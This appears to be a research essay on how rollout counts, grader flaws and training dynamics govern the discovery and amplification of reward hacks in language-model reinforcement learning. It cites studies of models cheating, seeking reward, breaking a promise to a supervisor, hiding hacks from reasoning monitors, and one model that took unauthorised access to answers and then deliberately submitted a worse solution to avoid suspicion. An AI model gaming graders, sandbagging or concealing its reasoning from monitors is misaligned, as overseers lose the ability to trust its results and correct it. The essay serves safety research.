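Suppose we estimate that a run had 205,000 rollouts, and the developer then reports an exploit that the starting policy produced once in 10 million attempts. Either the exploit appeared despite having only about a 2% chance, or the estimate is too low, or training made the exploit more likely before it first appeared. The last explanation is often the best, since learning easier tricks can lead to harder ones.

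The formula can also estimate an exploit's frequency from when it first appears, though not precisely. If an exploit first appears after a million rollouts, a 95% range for its frequency runs from about one in 40 million to one in 270,000.

### From one appearance to a habit

A single appearance of an exploit usually changes the policy little. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so it doesn't reinforce an exploit when all the honest attempts also pass, and reinforces it most when they all fail. Exploits therefore tend to become common on tasks that the policy can't yet solve honestly.

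Even then, the policy has to produce the exploit again before the trainer can reinforce it further. Suppose each rewarded appearance multiplies the exploit's frequency by g. Each wait is then shorter than the last by the same factor, and the average number of rollouts before the exploit becomes common is about

(1/p) × g/(g − 1)

For a one-in-a-million exploit, this comes to 1.1 million rollouts if each appearance makes the exploit ten times as frequent, 2 million if each doubles its frequency, and 11 million if each raises its frequency by 10%. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would usually be enough in the first two cases but not in the third. The exploit would almost certainly appear at least once in all three cases.

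Learning on other tasks can also undo the gain from one appearance of an exploit before the next. In the invented run, a one-in-a-million exploit appears about once every 490 steps. If unrelated updates reduce its frequency by 0.2% per step, the frequency falls by more than 60% between appearances. Each appearance would then have to multiply the frequency by about 2.7 to keep it level.

Developers face the same problem with honest solutions, which is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum of one success in 64 or 128 attempts, or a pass rate of at least 2–3%. The invented run makes 256 attempts at each bug, so a success rate of one in 128 gives an average of two successes per bug.

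The same standard is a sensible guide for an exploit that works on only one bug. But an exploit that works on every bug can appear in any of the 2,048,000 rollouts, so it needs a frequency of only about one in a million to appear twice. An exploit of a shared grader can therefore be much rarer than the practitioners' rule implies and still be reinforced repeatedly.

The rule is also meant to avoid wasting computation, and a model can still learn at a lower pass rate. One interviewee suggested including some tasks with a 0% pass rate, because they become learnable after the model has trained on easier ones.

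### Exploits that need little search

Many exploits with published frequencies are far too common for the rollout count to matter, including the incorrect fixes that were rewarded in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*.

Newer models still cheat at rates that a short run would reveal. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI safety and security company, that measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, at 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Several other developers' models had double-digit rates.

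Models also seem to be aware of the grader fairly often, which can make exploits easier to find. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic finding from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

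| Behaviour | Frequency | Rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fixes that passed the tests | 6.9% | 42 |
| Signs of grader awareness, Claude Opus 4.8 | about 5% | 59 |
| Cheating on Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Cheating on Gray Swan's benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| A one-in-a-million exploit, for comparison | 0.0001% | 3 million |

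These rates come from models that had already had some training, so they don't prove that the behaviours were common before reinforcement learning began. Google DeepMind's interpretability team provides some evidence that many were. In an informal research update, it concluded that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. In one test, the team gave the model an algorithmic problem with a timing script that the model could not edit, and measured how often it cheated.

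If a model already cheats in 1% of attempts when reinforcement learning begins, a run of 5.3 million rollouts contains about 53,000 examples of cheating even if the rate never rises. The discovery formula is then irrelevant, and the important question is whether training makes the cheating more or less frequent.

### Exploits that training amplifies

DeepSeek limited R1's preference reward to 400 steps because of this kind of amplification. Those steps produced 204,800 completions, and the reward models probably scored only some of them because the batches also included reasoning problems.

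*DeepSeek-R1* includes a chart in which the reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, falls, but it doesn't identify the run. The chart most likely comes from an experiment that used the reward for longer than the final R1 run, since DeepSeek kept that run's preference stage short to avoid this outcome. The run can't be R1-Zero, because DeepSeek trained that model only with rule-based rewards and attributes the hacking to its helpfulness reward model. The figure of 204,800 is therefore the amount of preference training that DeepSeek accepted, and it doesn't show where hacking begins.

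The policy could have learned to hack the reward model without finding anything rare. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The reward model gives each answer a numerical score, so if it overrates a style, answers with slightly more of that style score slightly higher, and training can push the policy in that direction from the first batch. DeepSeek had tried to prevent one such bias by keeping preferred and rejected answers similar in length.

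Coding performance may instead have fallen because the qualities that the reward model favoured conflicted with those needed for programming contests, much as NVIDIA's preference stage made Nemotron-Cascade worse at following precise instructions. DeepSeek's chart shows that a rising reward did not mean a better model, but it does not isolate a particular exploit or measure how often the policy used it.

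Google measured an exploit's frequency more directly. The safety card accompanying *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) analyzes shortcuts in one training run. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so its results are not hacking rates for Gemini 4 Argon itself.

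In this run, the training signal affected the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Over the run, features of solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run, after Google removed the reward's access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

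A 26% increase is tiny compared with the growth of an exploit from one in a million to the dominant behavior. The hacks must also have been fairly common at the start for Google to measure what share of them the model didn't mention. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as frequent, while mentioned ones fell by about 10%. In that case, anyone who searched the reasoning for hacking-related words would have wrongly concluded that hacking was becoming less common.

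Poor detection also weakens the discovery test. If a monitor catches 64% of an exploit's appearances, a clean report on 5.3 million rollouts is equivalent to a thorough check of only 3.4 million. The loss is much greater if the monitor is designed to detect a different kind of hack from the one the policy uses.

### How a general tendency changes the odds

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can learn one trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeking model can also behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

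To measure how strongly a model favoured its grader, researchers changed what the model believed and observed whether its behaviour changed. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, OpenAI's grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second set reversed these preferences. If each copy followed the preference its documents gave the grader, the difference between the copies' behaviour showed how strongly the model favoured the grader. The documents described only what each authority wanted, so the model had no example of an AI system obeying the grader to copy.

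They applied this to four checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader over other authorities tended to grow as training continued, while its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on some others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

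They also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards completing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing this belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, showed the same pattern. Later checkpoints might absorb the documents better or reason for longer, but Højmark and colleagues found that neither explained the results adequately. They could not rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one authority.

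This is good evidence that the tendency grew during one large run, but it does not show how many rollouts that took. The tendency was already present at the start of the period studied. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, both early and late checkpoints searched for the grader or opened its code in up to a third of attempts.

Reward-seeking matters for rollout counts because it can raise the probability of many exploits at once. In the earlier example, an exploit that needed three independent one-in-a-thousand choices had a probability of one in a billion. If the policy instead reads the grading script in 10% of attempts, and exploits a flaw it finds there in one in a thousand of those attempts, the exploit appears once in 10,000 attempts. A few tens of thousands of rollouts would almost certainly include it.

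An elaborate exploit is therefore not proof of an enormous search. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious. That sequence would be extremely unlikely if the model chose each step at random, but much less unlikely if it can plan.

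Training on reward hacking also seems to strengthen the general tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. On one coding-style choice, the shift towards the grader's preference grew from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Learning to exploit a few flawed tasks might therefore make the policy more likely to find other flaws, although the effect varied widely between the two models.

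### Exploits that rollouts miss

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents that described certain reward hacks, then used reinforcement learning in coding environments where those hacks worked. The model hacked in fewer than 1% of attempts at first, but learned to hack during training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, describes the experiment.

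The environments came from the training of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could have used the same hacks but did not. The flaws alone were apparently not enough to cause the hacking, and the documents gave the new model knowledge that the earlier one had either lacked or not used. The documents may not explain the whole difference, though, because Anthropic also trained the new model only in environments it knew were vulnerable, which gave the hacks more opportunities to earn reward.

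An exploit that starts in just under 1% of attempts is uncommon, but a search would still find it quickly. If the odds of an exploit grow by 10% per update, one that starts at 0.5% reaches half of all attempts in about 56 updates, compared with about 145 for one that starts at one in a million. The experiment is strong evidence that training can amplify an uncommon exploit, but it doesn't show that training can find one that the policy produces once in a billion attempts.

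Training doesn't always amplify an exploit, even when the grader has a flaw. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to make models learn hacks through reinforcement learning. EleutherAI varied the types of exploit and the training settings, and let some models try again after feedback. It tracked hacking by comparing the flawed grader's score with a secure grader's score. In one example run, the gap between the two scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Models learned hacking very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

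Both experiments suggest that knowing about a hack, or deliberately looking for one, can matter more than extra attempts. When the policy does neither, the number of rollouts still limits which hacks it finds during training.

Published cases are a biased sample. Researchers mostly study exploits that someone has noticed, and people are more likely to notice a behaviour once it is common. An exploit that appeared twice in a hundred million rollouts and then vanished would probably not appear in a technical report. The scarcity of reports of rare exploits is therefore weak evidence that they do not occur.

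There is even less evidence about solutions that no rollout has sampled, including the odd extremes that *Edge instantiation* warns about. If such a solution has a starting probability of one in 10^18, a run of 100 million independent rollouts has a one-in-ten-billion chance of finding it. To reach it, the policy would need a series of rewarded steps towards it or enough understanding of the grader to work it out. The cases above show that training can amplify exploits and make a model more attentive to its grader, but they neither show nor rule out that these processes lead all the way to the most extreme solutions.

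### What better graders, early stopping and task filtering change

A better grader removes exploits or makes them harder to carry out. If a fix reduces an exploit's frequency from one in a million to one in 10 million, the chance that it appears at least once in R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts falls from 99.5% to 41%. The same tenfold reduction would do little against a common exploit, because cutting its frequency from 1% to 0.1% would still leave about 5,300 rewarded examples. For a common exploit, the developer has to fix the flaw completely or at least stop the exploit from earning a higher score than honest attempts.

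One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that checking a grader for reward hacking takes "many many iterations". thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google scans its training environments for flaws and fixes them, partly using signals from its monitors. But Google avoids using those monitors as a training signal, because a model could learn to hide its reasoning from them. The small run in which unmentioned hacks became more common shows why it matters whether monitors are used to fix environments or to train the model.

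The total count is also less informative if a developer fixes graders during a run, because only rollouts scored while a flaw existed could have exploited it. If the flaw existed for only the first 500,000 of 5.3 million rollouts, N for that exploit is 500,000. If a new flaw enters the grader partway through the run, N includes only the rollouts scored after that point.

Early stopping limits both discovery and amplification, but it works better when exploits are rare and grow slowly. If an exploit's odds grow by 1% per update, they increase about 54-fold over 400 updates. An exploit that starts at 1% of outputs would then reach about 35%, while one that starts at one in a million would reach about one in 19,000. If the odds grow by 10% per update, both would become dominant well before step 400. DeepSeek's limit of 400 steps suits its own reward model and settings, so other developers can't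 assume it is safe for them.

Task filtering affects which exploits receive reinforcement. Removing tasks that the policy can't solve honestly eliminates the groups in which a lone exploit would get its largest advantage. Dropping tasks once the pass rate reaches about 70% limits how long an exploit can earn reward on any one task, though by then the policy may have learned to use it on other tasks.

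A filter based only on pass rates can admit tasks that can't be solved honestly. Suppose the policy passes such a task 2% of the time by cheating. In a trial of 64 attempts, it has a 73% chance of passing at least once, which would satisfy the rule of one success in 64. Every success on that task during training would then be a hack. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a task with a 0% pass rate might be infeasible unless another person had solved it without seeing the answer. The same check would be just as useful for tasks with a 2% pass rate, and it would also help to examine how the model passed.
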